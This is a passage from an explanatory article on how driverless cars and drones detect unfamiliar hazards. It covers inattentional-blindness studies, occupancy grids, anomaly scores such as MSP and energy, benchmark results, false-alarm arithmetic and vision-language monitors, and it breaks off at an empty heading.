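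They demonstrated the method on two events recorded by Waymo cars, a sudden cut-in and a car that stopped abruptly while turning right. They suggest using it to model reaction times, but did not compare its results with any measured reaction times. They also point out that it needs a filter for relevance, because a car stopping unexpectedly on a parallel road may be surprising without mattering to the driver. Another limit is that the network predicts only position. If a parked car starts to smoke, it stays where the network predicted, so the method measures no surprise.

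Drivers who notice a danger don't always react as soon as they can. *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026) found that drivers facing an oncoming car tend to wait before they respond. How long they wait depends on the time left, how uncertain they are and what the surroundings allow them to do. Waiting makes sense if the other driver may still return to their own lane, since swerving too early could put both cars in each other's path.

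The formula gives the reaction times of drivers who were looking at the road and reacted, so it does not measure how often drivers notice a hazard. Engström and colleagues examined 60 events and excluded 19, five because the driver did not respond and 14 because the driver looked away from the road at the critical time. These exclusions make sense for a benchmark of attentive driving, but they amount to nearly a third of the sample. The sample consisted entirely of crashes and near crashes, so such cases presumably make up a much smaller share of ordinary driving.

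### Missing what is in plain view

Drivers can also miss unexpected things while looking at the road. Psychologists call it inattentional blindness when someone fails to notice a visible but unexpected thing while attending to something else. In the best-known demonstration, Simons and Chabris showed people a 75-second video of two teams, one in white shirts and one in black, each passing a basketball. They had to count the passes made by one team. After about 45 seconds, either a woman with an open umbrella or a woman in a gorilla suit walked through the players, staying on screen for five seconds.

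Of the 192 people whose results counted, 46% did not notice her. The experiment had 16 versions with 12 people in each, so the differences between single versions are unreliable, but broader comparisons show what made people miss her. More people missed her in versions with transparent, overlapping images (58%) than in versions with ordinary video (33%). More also missed her when they had to count bounced and thrown passes separately (55%) than when they kept one count (36%).

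Whether people noticed the gorilla also depended on which team they watched. The gorilla suit was black, and 73% of those counting the white team's passes missed it, compared with 42% of those counting the black team's. People were filtering the scene by colour to do their task, so those watching the white team ignored the gorilla along with the black shirts. In another version, the gorilla stopped in the middle, faced the camera and thumped its chest. It was on screen for nine seconds, but six of 12 viewers missed it.

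Researchers have found similar failures in professionals doing their own work, not only in students given an artificial task. Most of the figures below for professionals come from *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a 2024 review by Hults, Ding and colleagues. The road-scene figures come from an experiment by Kristen Pammer and colleagues, described in *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation*.

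| People | Task | Unexpected thing | Missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 192 observers, mostly students | Counting basketball passes | Gorilla, or woman with umbrella | 46% |
| 24 radiologists | Searching lung scans for nodules | Picture of a gorilla | 83% |
| 50 radiologists | Searching chest scans for nodules | Large breast mass | 66% |
| Police trainees | Simulated traffic stop | Gun on the dashboard | 58% |
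| Experienced police officers | Simulated traffic stop | Gun on the dashboard | 33% |
| Viewers of road images | Looking at driving scenes | Child running towards the road | 10% |
| Viewers of road images | Looking at driving scenes | Person standing close to the road | Over half |

In 2013, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of lung scans for nodules, and put a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule into the last set. Twenty of the radiologists missed it, though eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked straight at it. All 25 people without medical training missed it too, though they were also much worse at finding nodules.

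The breast mass study avoids one objection to the gorilla study, which is that a gorilla has no medical importance, so a radiologist loses nothing by ignoring it. Hults and colleagues have a different reservation about the breast mass study, because the same scan also showed swollen lymph nodes. A radiologist who noticed one problem might have started looking for others, so the second would no longer have been wholly unexpected. This affects whether the failure counts as inattentional blindness, but the radiologists missed the mass either way.

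The road scenes are the closest to driving, and their results are the most encouraging for people: nine out of ten viewers noticed the running child, who was the more urgent danger. But looking at pictures is easier than driving, which also requires steering, judging gaps and watching the mirrors. Hults and colleagues cite research in which drivers were less likely to notice pedestrians crossing when they used an augmented-reality display, which projects information over the view of the road. In a flight simulator study that Simons and Chabris mention, some pilots using a similar display tried to land without noticing another aircraft on the runway.

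The same failure may cause a common kind of crash. *Inattentional blindness for a gun during a simulated police vehicle stop* compares these experiments with "looked but failed to see" accidents, in which a car driver pulls out in front of a motorcycle. But crash investigators can rarely establish what a driver was paying attention to, so the experiments are better evidence that such failures happen than of how often they cause crashes.

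The percentages don't apply directly to driving. In an earlier version of the basketball experiment, people who watched the video without counting passes always noticed the woman with the umbrella. A driver on an empty road also has attention to spare and would probably notice something unexpected, but a driver merging across two lanes is much more like someone counting passes.

Experience seems to help people notice the unexpected when it matters to their job. Experienced officers were more likely than trainees to notice the gun, which could have killed them. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) hid a gorilla in a fingerprint, and fingerprint examiners were less likely than beginners to notice it. Robson and Tangen think this was because the examiners were better at filtering out whatever was irrelevant to matching the prints. An experienced driver may likewise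 be quick to notice a car drifting out of its lane but slow to notice something that has never mattered on the road before.

Hults and colleagues report that an analysis of 74 groups of participants found little connection between standard measures of cognitive ability and noticing an unexpected object. If this is right, nobody can reliably predict who will notice.

### Did they really see nothing?

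Most of these experiments rely on asking people whether they noticed anything unusual. People who did notice something may still say no because they are unsure of what they saw, or worry that saying yes will suggest they weren't doing the task. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, tested this possibility in five experiments with more than 25,000 people.

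In the first experiment, participants judged which arm of a cross was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line also appeared near one edge of the display for a fifth of a second. Of the 374 people in the analysis, 107 said they had noticed nothing unusual. The researchers then told them about the line and asked which side it was on. If those 107 people had seen nothing, about half should have guessed correctly, but 63.6% did. In a later, larger version, even people who were highly confident they had noticed nothing did better than chance.

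The researchers also showed some people no extra object, to find out how readily people say they noticed something. In the fifth experiment, participants counted bouncing squares, and for some of them a coloured shape crossed the screen for five seconds. Only 7% of those shown no shape said they had noticed something, while 29% of those shown one said they hadn't. By the researchers' measure of how well people could tell the two cases apart, people with no leaning towards either answer would have made each mistake about 16% of the time. Participants therefore leaned towards saying they had noticed nothing.

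However, those who said no remembered little about the object that had crossed the screen for five seconds. When the researchers asked them about its shape and colour, they did only slightly better than guessing, with scores that correspond to being right about 55% of the time on shape and 52% on colour. They did no better than chance on which side of the screen it had been, which is what a driver would most need to know.

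In objections published with the paper, one reviewer reasoned that if 39 of the 107 people guessed the wrong side, about 39 others must have guessed the right side by luck. That leaves 29 who had seen something, and lowers the rate of blindness from 28.6% to 20.9%. The reviewer concluded that the usual question overestimates blindness by at most about eight percentage points across the five experiments. The reviewer also noticed that 18 people were highly confident that they had seen nothing, yet also highly confident in their answer about the side, and suspected that these people had misread the questions.

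Another reviewer pointed out that many earlier studies, including the gorilla experiment, had asked several follow-up questions. The reviewer also suggested that the correct guesses might come from unconscious processing. Nartker and colleagues replied that awareness comes in degrees, so it is a mistake to sort people into those who saw the object and those who didn't. They think inattention weakens perception but doesn't eliminate it.

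That question matters a great deal for theories of consciousness, but less for road safety. A driver has to brake for a child without being asked which side the child is on. An impression so weak that it shows up only in the forced guesses of thousands of people is unlikely to make a driver brake, whether or not it was conscious.

### What people still do better

The human advantage that this evidence still supports is broad knowledge, which lets people make sense of an odd event once they have noticed it. The evidence that they reliably notice such events is much weaker. A sudden change can draw people's attention before they identify it, but a demanding task can keep them from noticing a person in a gorilla suit who is in view for nine seconds. Lidar scans a car's whole surroundings many times a second without being diverted by another task, although the software may still discard what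 it registers. No experiment described here tested a driver and an unmanned vehicle on the same unexpected event, so it remains unclear which is better at noticing one.

What people know also has some effect on what they notice. Simons and Chabris cite experiments in which people busy with another task usually noticed their own name when it appeared unexpectedly, but tended to miss it if one letter was changed. The running child in the road scenes may have stood out because viewers understood the danger, though a running figure also looks different from a standing one.

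But knowledge helps most after people notice something unexpected. Suppose a driver on a country road meets a saddled horse with no rider. The driver may never have seen this before, but knows that saddled horses usually have riders, that riders fall off, and that frightened horses bolt. So the driver slows down for the horse and also for the next bend, where a fallen rider may be lying in the road out of sight. The driver inferred this second hazard from knowledge that has little to do with driving, and didn't need to find it on a list of road hazards.

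Support for this advantage comes mostly from cases like that one and from the opinions of engineers such as Ed Olson, because experiments on inattentional blindness test whether people notice something, not whether they understand it. The experiments give no reason to doubt the advantage, though. Viewers who noticed the woman in the gorilla suit needed no training to know that she was not part of the game.

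## Can a vehicle detect something it cannot name?

In principle, a vehicle can avoid something it cannot name, just as a person can. Lidar pulses bounce off a sofa whether or not "sofa" is one of the software's categories. Engineers have two main ways to use this kind of information. The software can work out which parts of the space ahead are occupied without naming what is there, or it can calculate how unlike the training data each part of a scene looks and flag whatever looks strange enough.

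### Detecting occupied space

Lidar clustering is the simplest way to find occupied space. The software fits a surface to the lowest points and removes them as road, then groups the remaining points that lie close together, for example within half a metre of a neighbour. Each group becomes an object with a position and a size but no name. A sofa ten metres ahead might return several hundred points, which makes it easy to detect.

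Low objects are harder to detect. If a lidar's beams are 0.35 degrees apart vertically, neighbouring beams are about 31 centimetres apart at 50 metres, so a plank 15 centimetres high can lie between two of them. At 20 metres the gap is 12 centimetres and at least one beam must hit the plank, but a car travelling at 20 metres a second needs about 29 metres to stop. The few points returned from the plank are also close to the road surface, and the software may remove them along with the points from the road.

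Free-space estimation instead measures how far the drivable surface continues in each direction and treats the place where it ends as an obstacle. A camera is enough for this, because a network can learn what road looks like without learning to recognize obstacles such as sofas. Roads vary in appearance, so the network may mistake a patch of fresh asphalt for an obstacle, or a grey board for road.

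An occupancy grid adds memory. It divides the surroundings into cells and stores the probability that each is occupied. A laser pulse that ends in a cell raises the probability, and one that passes through lowers it. The update is Bayes' theorem written in odds:

new odds = old odds × P(reading | occupied) / P(reading | empty)

Suppose a pulse has a 70% chance of ending in a cell if the cell is occupied and a 30% chance if it is empty. Starting from even odds, one such hit raises the probability that the cell is occupied to 70%, and three raise it to 93%, so a single stray reflection doesn't stop the car. Combining readings also delays detection when an object enters an empty cell. If each pulse that passes through multiplies the odds by two-thirds, ten of them lower the probability from 50% to 1.7%, and it then takes five hits to raise it above 50%. At one reading per scan and ten scans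 a second, five hits take half a second. Developers shorten the delay by limiting how close the probability can get to 0% or 100%.

Newer systems use occupancy networks, which divide space into small cubes and predict which ones are occupied, using camera images, lidar or both. Developers can produce much of the training data automatically from lidar recordings, since each cube needs only the label "occupied" or "free". A sofa in the training data therefore counts as occupied space rather than background, even if nobody has drawn a box around it. The network still learns from examples, so it can miss shapes unlike any it has trained on.

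All these methods allow a vehicle to brake for something it cannot identify, as the Cruise robotaxi did, too late, for "occupied space".

### What occupancy does not show

Fraunhofer's *Where driverless cars still have some catching up to do* lists the unidentifiable object on the road as one of the standard difficulties for driverless cars. The object might be an empty plastic bag that the car can drive over, a heavy package that could wreck it, or even a person in fancy dress.

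The table compares what the shape of a thing shows with what a driver should usually do about it.

| Ahead | What the sensors measure | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Sofa | A solid object 80 cm high | Stop or steer round it |
| Empty plastic bag | An object 40 cm high, drifting | Drive on |
| Floodwater | A flat surface, or few laser returns | Stop |
| Fire hose in use | A ridge a few centimetres high, or nothing | Stop, unless a firefighter waves the car across |
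| Warning tape | A thin strip with a few returns, or nothing | Keep out of the area behind it |

An object's shape leads the car to the right action for the sofa, but not for warning tape or a fire hose. A car can break through the tape undamaged, but the danger is in the area the tape closes off. Driving over a fire hose may not damage the car either, but it can interrupt the water supply to firefighters inside a building.

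The braking rule given earlier depends on the probability that an obstacle is real, the harm B from a needless stop, and the harm H from hitting the obstacle. Occupancy methods help estimate the probability but give little information about H. For an empty bag, H is close to zero, so the car should drive on even if the bag is certainly there.

Developers can have the software assume the worst about an object it cannot identify, as Cruise did. This protects the person in fancy dress, but it also makes the vehicle stop for bags. It does not help with floodwater or tape, because the software may not detect them as occupying space. Movement gives some further evidence, since a bag, unlike a package, drifts and changes shape, but software that uses such evidence has begun to identify the object.

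### Scoring unfamiliarity

An anomaly score is a number that says how unlike the training data an input, or part of it, appears. The oldest one in common use needs only the percentages that a classifier already produces. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, took the highest of them, the maximum softmax probability:

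MSP = the largest of exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)]

Here zᵢ is the classifier's score for category i. The software flags an input as unfamiliar if its MSP is at or below a chosen threshold. Networks tend to give unfamiliar inputs lower percentages than familiar ones, but *Igeood* (2022) points out that softmax percentages are often bunched near the extremes, which makes the two groups hard to separate. Hendrycks and Gimpel themselves warned that the percentage alone is a misleading measure of confidence.

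In the earlier example, a car scored 2.0, 0.5 and 0.1 and a sofa exactly 10 lower on each, yet both had an MSP of 73%. The energy score keeps the information that softmax cancels out. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, defined it as

E = −T × ln[exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + … + exp(zₙ/T)]

T is a constant called the temperature, usually set to 1. The car has an energy of −2.32 and the sofa 7.68, a difference of exactly 10. The two measures are closely related, because with T at 1

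ln(MSP) = highest score + E

For the car this is 2.0 − 2.32, and for the sofa it is −8.0 + 7.68. Both equal −0.32, the logarithm of 73%, because the sofa's higher energy offsets its lower top score.

The same thing happens with real pictures. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a familiar image and an unfamiliar one had almost identical softmax confidence (1.0 and 0.99) but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. Unfamiliar inputs have the higher energy. The sign is easy to confuse, partly because some researchers report the negative of the energy. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) gives the same formula but states the relation backwards.

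Energy helps only if an unknown object scores low for every category. An elephant that a detector labels "cow" with a score of 0.96 would probably look familiar by this measure too.

### Two measures of a detector

Average precision (AP) measures how well a detector ranks anomalies above ordinary things. Precision is the share of flagged items that are anomalies. To calculate AP, researchers sort all items by anomaly score, record the precision at each anomaly, and average the results. If three anomalies come first, third and tenth, the precisions are 1, 2/3 and 3/10, and the AP is 66%. A random ranking has an AP roughly equal to the share of anomalies in the data, which can be far below 1%.

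The false-positive rate at 95% detection, or FPR95, is the share of ordinary pixels or lidar points that a detector flags when its threshold is low enough to flag 95% of the anomalous ones. A lower rate is better. A detector can do well on one of AP and FPR95 and terribly on the other, because AP depends mostly on the anomalies it ranks highest and FPR95 on those it ranks near the bottom.

### From single pixels to whole objects

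A detector that scores each pixel separately tends to produce ragged results, with high anomaly scores along the edges of ordinary objects. Many current methods score regions instead. The network divides the picture into about a hundred overlapping masks, each covering what may be one object or surface, and gives each mask a category. A pixel is anomalous if no mask of a known category covers it.

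Yan and Elger (2026), in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, set out the calculation, which comes from an earlier method called Maskomaly. For each confident mask of a known category, the software multiplies m, the degree to which the pixel belongs to the mask, by p, the network's confidence in the mask's category:

anomaly score = 1 − the largest m × p

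A pixel of plain asphalt might belong to a mask at 0.98, and the model might be 0.95 confident that the mask is road, which gives an anomaly score of 0.07. A pixel on a cardboard box might belong to the same mask at only 0.10 and to no other mask, which gives a score of 0.905. Maskomaly combines this score with the output of four masks that happened to respond to strange objects in tests, so part of the method is based more on observation than on theory.

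On RoadAnomaly, a set of 60 photographs of animals, rocks and debris, scoring each pixel by MSP gave an AP of 20.59% and an FPR95 of 68.44%. A mask-based method called RbA ("rejected by all") raised AP to 78.45% and cut FPR95 to 11.83%. The networks differ in other ways too, so masks may not account for the whole improvement.

PixOOD, another current method, compares small patches of the picture with stored examples, a thousand for each known category, and flags a patch that doesn't plausibly fit any known category. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a version fast enough for a vehicle. With pictures reduced to 640 pixels across, it processes 75 frames a second on a small onboard computer, compared with about 4 before. On railway scenes of that size with computer-generated obstacles, its AP was 39.51% and its FPR95 was 37.43%, much worse than PixOOD's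 results on full-size road pictures.

Open-set detectors draw boxes around possible objects and label some of them "unknown". They have to distinguish unknown objects from both known objects and background, but ordinary confidence scores are bad at separating unknown objects from background. Zhang and colleagues added a small program that estimates whether a box contains any object. It uses the detector's confidence, the size and position of the box, and the average strength of the active units in the detector's last hidden layer. A box with low confidence but a high estimate is labeled "unknown".

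This raised the gap between the scores of unknown objects and those of background from 0.126 to 0.538. On 890 everyday photographs containing 1,853 unknown objects, the detector found 39.2% of them, averaged over looser and stricter standards of overlap, and gave unknown objects a known name 308 times. Four earlier methods found between 9.6% and 37.6% and made between 881 and 4,131 such naming errors, which can outnumber the objects because a detector can put several boxes on one object. The added program took minutes to train, but it trained on about 400 photographs in which people had marked the unknown objects, so it had examples to learn from.

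### How good are current detectors?

Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues released the newest test, *DriveOSS*, in October 2026. They drove a car with six cameras and a 128-beam lidar through 52 scenes in clear, cloudy, rainy and snowy weather and at night, and labelled 12,661 frames point by point. They trained each network only on scenes with 19 known categories, then tested it on scenes that also contained other objects, such as boxes, ladders, office chairs and shopping carts.

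No detector did well on both average precision (AP) and FPR95, the false positive rate when a detector finds 95% of the anomalous points. LIDO, a lidar method, had the best FPR95 at 32.66%, but its AP was only 4.44%. The Mask4Former3D network with RbA scoring had the best AP at 12.57%, but its FPR95 was 100%. It ranked some unknown objects near the top and others so low that finding 95% of the anomalous points would have meant flagging every point.

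Yan and colleagues also fixed a threshold on one set of scenes and applied it to another, as a vehicle's developers would have to. They measured the overlap between the points a detector flagged and the truly unknown ones, as a share of all points in either group. The best result was 1.07%, or about one point in ninety. The false flags also made known objects harder to recognize. LIDO's average overlap for the known categories fell from 40.99% to 22.98% once it could label points as unknown.

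No anomaly score worked best with every network. With one lidar network, MSP had an FPR95 of 47.32% and energy had 82.59%. Lower is better, so this is the opposite of what the sofa example would suggest. Energy preserves information about the size of the network's scores, which helps only if those scores are lower for unknown objects.

Results are better on STU, a slightly older lidar test that also uses real objects. *ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) added eight cameras to LIDO and retrained parts of it. AP rose from 27.54% to 35.67%, and FPR95 fell from 34.85% to 10.61%. An average scan has about 99,000 points, of which 45 belong to an unknown object. At 95% detection, the improved system flags about 42 of the 45, but it still wrongly flags roughly 10,500 ordinary points.

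Most of the improvement over LIDO didn't depend on the cameras showing the object. When Zhang, Wang and Zuo gave the trained system pictures from a different part of the same drive, AP fell only to 34.96%. This makes it doubtful that the gain came from images of the current scene, as they claim.

The table lists these results alongside some from camera tests. The STU and DriveOSS figures are based on lidar points, while the others are based on pixels. Anomalies are also rarer in some tests than in others, so small differences between rows mean little.

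| Test | Unknown objects | Detector | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LostAndFound, road area only | Small objects on the road | PixOOD | 87.46% | 1.81% |
| LostAndFound, whole picture | The same | PixOOD | 0.20% | 70.49% |
| Fishyscapes Static | Pasted into street photographs | PEBAL | 92.08% | 1.52% |
| RoadAnomaly | Real animals, rocks and debris | PEBAL | 45.10% | 44.58% |
| STU | Real objects | ReinSeg | 35.67% | 10.61% |
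| DriveOSS | Real objects, some staged | LIDO | 4.44% | 32.66% |
| DriveOSS | The same | Mask4Former3D with RbA | 12.57% | 100% |

The first two rows come from the same detector and the same pictures. Standard tests score only the road and pavement. When de Martino and colleagues scored the whole picture, false detections in the buildings, trees and sky reduced the AP to almost zero.

The choice of test objects matters as much. PEBAL, a method from 2022, was trained on street photographs with objects pasted into them. It did far better on test images made the same way than on photographs of real hazards. Pasted objects can have the wrong lighting or unnaturally sharp edges, and a network can learn to detect those flaws.

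Real objects avoid this problem, but researchers have to place many of them by hand. In DriveOSS, the researchers placed some on or beside the road and came across others by chance. Teams stage objects they can carry and set down safely, so staged objects are mostly whole, stationary and harmless. Nobody stages a burning car, a collapsing scaffold or a mattress in mid-air. High scores on such tests would show that a detector can find a chair on the road, which current detectors cannot yet do reliably.

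### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a detector checks ten frames a second, wrongly flags 5% of ordinary frames, and correctly flags 95% of the frames that show something unknown. It checks 36,000 frames an hour, so it raises about 1,800 false flags an hour, one every two seconds. Suppose also that ten hours of driving include 30 truly anomalous frames, three seconds' worth. The detector flags 28.5 of them on average, along with about 18,000 ordinary frames:

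share of flags that are correct = 28.5 / (28.5 + 17,998.5) ≈ 0.16%

Anomalous frames are so rare that a detector with 95% accuracy on both ordinary and anomalous frames is wrong about more than 99.8% of the frames it flags. For half of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one in 12,600 ordinary frames.

Even 5% is optimistic, because published rates count individual pixels or points, and a single cluster of wrongly flagged points is enough to flag a whole frame. A system that flags 10,500 ordinary points per scan would probably flag almost every scan.

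Tracking an object over time removes many false flags but delays the alarm slightly. Suppose the software raises an alarm only when it has flagged the same place in at least three of the last five frames. If errors in different frames are independent, the false-positive rate falls from 5% to about 0.12%, or 42 false alarms an hour, while the detection rate rises to 99.9%. About 6.7% of alarms are then correct.

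Restricting the search to the road also reduces false flags. If nine-tenths of them come from trees, buildings and sky, ignoring those areas leaves 180 an hour. Adding the three-in-five rule brings the calculated rate down to one false alarm every 22 hours.

But errors in successive frames are not independent. An odd manhole cover looks odd in every frame until the car has passed it. If such lasting errors make up only a tenth of the 180 false flags an hour, about 18 an hour survive the tracking rule, and the share of alarms that are correct drops to about 14%. There is little published evidence on how much tracking helps, because most tests, including DriveOSS, score single frames.

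There is better evidence for restricting the search to the road. Yan and Elger had the software outline the road and look for holes in it, then compare each hole with written descriptions of known categories to rule out ordinary cars and people. On a set of LostAndFound pictures, this raised Maskomaly's AP from 17.20% to 67.41% and cut its FPR95 from 35.72% to 11.20%. The method made little difference on RoadAnomaly, where the objects are larger and more varied.

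The restriction also excludes hazards that haven't reached the road yet, such as a mattress working loose from the roof of a van or a falling tree. A drone has no road, so its software would need some other way to decide which parts of the view matter.

Easing off the accelerator for a false alarm does much less harm than braking hard, so B is smaller and a lower probability justifies easing off. But a car that did this for 1,800 false alarms an hour would never reach normal speed.

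### What ordinary driving data cannot teach

Most of these detectors learn from familiar data alone. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied when that can be enough. A program trains on familiar examples, then sorts a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs without knowing how common the unfamiliar ones are. The task counts as learnable if, for every kind of unfamiliar input under consideration, enough training data brings the program's error arbitrarily close to the lowest that any of its possible rules could achieve.

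A detector provably cannot, in general, learn to tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones when the two overlap, meaning that the same input could be either. Suppose a dark, shiny patch in a camera image could be wet asphalt or a sheet of steel. It appears in one in a thousand ordinary frames and in one in ten frames with debris. If half of all frames contain debris, such a patch is debris 99% of the time, and the car should brake. If one frame in ten thousand contains debris, the patch is debris only 1% of the time. The best rule depends on how common debris is and how often it looks like this, and ordinary driving data can't provide either number, however much of it is collected.

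Learning to detect new kinds of input can be impossible even when they do not overlap with familiar ones. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves that this can hold even under a looser definition of learnability, which lets the amount of training data needed vary from case to case. Any finite set of examples leaves gaps, and an input that falls in a gap could be either something familiar that was missing from the examples or something new.

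They also showed that the task becomes learnable when a wide enough margin separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. For example, suppose a program measures only length, every familiar object is between 3 and 6 metres long, and every unfamiliar one is more than a metre outside that range. The program accepts any object whose length is within a metre of a training example and flags the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar object, and as the training examples fill the range, it stops flagging familiar ones.

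Fang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for pictures that differ clearly from the training data in both content and style. They advise against expecting one method to work everywhere. Their extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves similar limits for detectors that only have to rank inputs, so choosing a better threshold would not avoid the problem.

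Detectors may still work on the road despite these theorems. A brown sofa on grey asphalt is far from anything familiar, and another sensor can turn an overlap into a margin, as when lidar picks up the raised edge of the steel sheet. But the theorems are a reason to treat good test results with caution. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because the data in the usual tests happen to have helpful properties, such as a wide margin. The margin is much narrower for a man in a dark coat lying beside a row of bin bags.

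### Unfamiliar events made of familiar objects

DriveOSS counts only unknown physical obstacles as anomalies, so a street where forty pedestrians are running away from the same doorway contains none. Each pedestrian scores high for "pedestrian", so the energy is low, and a mask of a known category covers each one. Even a perfect detector of unknown objects would flag nothing on that street, and it would have flagged nothing in San Francisco when the Nissan hit the woman, because cars and pedestrians are familiar objects.

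Looking at one frame at a time makes this worse, because familiar and unfamiliar events then overlap in a way that prevents a detector from learning to separate them. A picture of a police car halfway between two lanes can be identical whether the officer is changing lanes or weaving across them to run a traffic break, and only the sequence of frames distinguishes the two. A score based on how far road users depart from their predicted paths, like the one Waymo's researchers built to measure surprise, might detect the weaving but would miss a row of cones, because the cones stay where the software predicts.

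Developers could instead score how unfamiliar a whole scene is, but almost every scene is new. Even if the software records only which of DriveOSS's 19 categories are present, there are 524,288 possible combinations, most of which probably never occur in its training data. Adding positions and speeds makes every moment of driving unique. Nearly all new arrangements are harmless, such as a bus, two cyclists and a fence with no building in sight.

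An anomaly score measures only how often the software has processed something similar, so it may be no higher for a crowd running from a doorway than for a crowd running for a train. A driver would slow down for the crowd at the doorway because people who all run from the same place are usually running from something, and it may be about to follow them out. The software would need to know why people run to make the same inference.

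## Do models with general knowledge understand unusual events?

Driving data sets have no labels for the knowledge that makes a driver wary of a crowd running from a doorway, but the internet contains a lot of it. News reports describe floods, manuals explain police signals, and captioned photographs show burning cars. A model trained on such text and images therefore has information about events that no robotaxi has recorded. In a talk published by AI Engineer, a Waymo researcher gave Google's Gemini model a clip of a flock of birds taking off in front of a car. The model described the birds correctly and gave slowing down as the expected response. This one hand-picked clip shows that a general model can interpret an unusual event, but not how often it does so correctly.

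Developers can use a model's general knowledge to search a scene for anything named in a text prompt, to ask whether a scene contains something abnormal, or to build a driving model that writes out its reasoning before it chooses a path.

### Detectors that work from a written prompt

An open-vocabulary detector relies on a model such as CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures to turn both images and words into lists of numbers. An image region and a word with similar meanings get similar numbers. If a developer adds "mattress" to the prompt, the detector can look for mattresses without labelled examples or retraining, but somebody still has to think of adding the word.

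*Language-Guided Open-World Anomaly Segmentation* (Reichard, Brasch and colleagues, 2025) describes software that first finds an unknown region in a picture and then names it. The software compares each part of the picture with the names of ordinary street categories and marks the parts where no name fits clearly better than the others. It then takes candidate words from a large dictionary or an image-tagging model, adds the one that best matches the marked region to the category names, and labels the picture again.

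On the RoadAnomaly photographs, the version with the tagging model reached an average precision of 84.7%, with a false-positive rate of 14.9% at 95% detection. The dictionary version reached 76.5% and 27.4%. The tagging version may need more computing power than a vehicle has. The method also treats the most uncertain tenth of any picture as a starting point for an unknown object. Every RoadAnomaly picture contains an unknown object, so the test doesn't show what happens on an ordinary street. The planner also needs more than an object's name to decide what to do, because it can't tell from the word "hose" whether firefighters are using the hose.

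### Asking whether something is wrong

A vision-language model can also answer an open question, such as whether anything ahead is abnormal, without anyone specifying the possible answers in advance. Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023) showed why this could help in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*. In a driving simulator, they placed a billboard with a stop sign on it beside one route and a truck carrying a traffic light on another. Every such scene made the simulated car stop somewhere unsafe, such as on a freeway. The detector had found something that looked like a stop sign, but it had no knowledge that drivers don't have to obey a stop sign in an advertisement. A language model can supply that knowledge when given a description of the scene.

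A general model can lose its openness to unnamed events when developers specialise it. *VLM-AutoDrive* (2026) describes how to train a vision-language model to recognise dangerous driving events. Adding a new type of event, such as a sudden stop, requires new caption templates and training questions, so someone must again name the event in advance.

Language models are also slow. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor for a delivery drone, designed to account for this delay. The monitor works in six steps.

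1. Before the flight, the drone records ordinary operation. Software describes each recording in words, such as "a bicycle tyre on the ground", and a small language model turns the description into a vector.
2. During the flight, the software does the same with the current view and compares the new vector with the stored ones.
3. If the view is less familiar than 95% of the ordinary recordings, the software flags it.
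4. A flag sends the description to a larger language model, which either lets the drone carry on or picks a fallback that the developers prepared, such as landing in a field.
5. Meanwhile, the planner keeps the fallbacks available. It computes a path to each one and requires all the paths to be identical for as long as the answer might take. In practice, the drone slows down and descends.
6. When the answer arrives, the drone either resumes its flight or takes the chosen fallback.

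The simplest version of the comparison in step 2 is

anomaly score = −(the highest cosine similarity between the new vector and any stored vector)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The score is the negative of this similarity, so a view that closely matches something in the recordings scores near −1, and an unfamiliar view scores higher.

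In 500 simulated scenarios that allowed the language model 1.5 seconds to answer, the drone always reached the fallback the model chose if the planner accounted for this delay. It did so in 23% of scenarios when the planner ignored the delay, and in 15% when the planner began looking for a fallback only after the alarm. These figures don't measure whether the model chose correctly. In a separate written test, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the harmless ones. In a test with a real drone, an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground triggered the fast check, and the language model correctly let the drone land.

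The language models in that study are long out of date, but some of the design's limits don't depend on them. The threshold is set to flag one ordinary view in twenty, so most of what reaches the slow model will be false alarms. The slow model also receives only what the fast check flags. Written descriptions help because they can include relations, such as a traffic light on a truck. But if the description lists forty pedestrians and omits that they are all running from the same doorway, both models receive a description of an ordinary street.

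A drone can hover while it waits, but a car that stops in a freeway lane creates a new hazard. The design's mathematical guarantee holds only if the answer arrives within the allotted time. When Sinha and colleagues queried GPT-4 over the internet and had it reason before answering, responses took 18.9 seconds on average.

### Waymo's fast and slow networks

Waymo's software also pairs a fast network with a slower vision-language model. The slower model supplies only what Waymo calls semantic "hints", such as the warning about a burning car, because the company found that such models are too slow for real-time control and lack spatial awareness.

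Waymo's largest models are too big to run in a car, so engineers use them as "teachers" and train smaller "student" models to reproduce their outputs, a process called distillation. According to Waymo, the students retain the teachers' superior performance, but its account gives no figures for rare events. Performance seems most likely to be lost on these events, because a student learns from the teacher's outputs on particular examples. If none of the examples shows a flooded road, the student may not learn much of what the teacher could have taught it about floods.

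In autumn 2026, a year after the company described this design, its vehicles drove into coned-off freeway lanes. The public record doesn't show whether the vision-language model gave no useful hint about the closures or something else took priority over it.

### Driving models that reason in words

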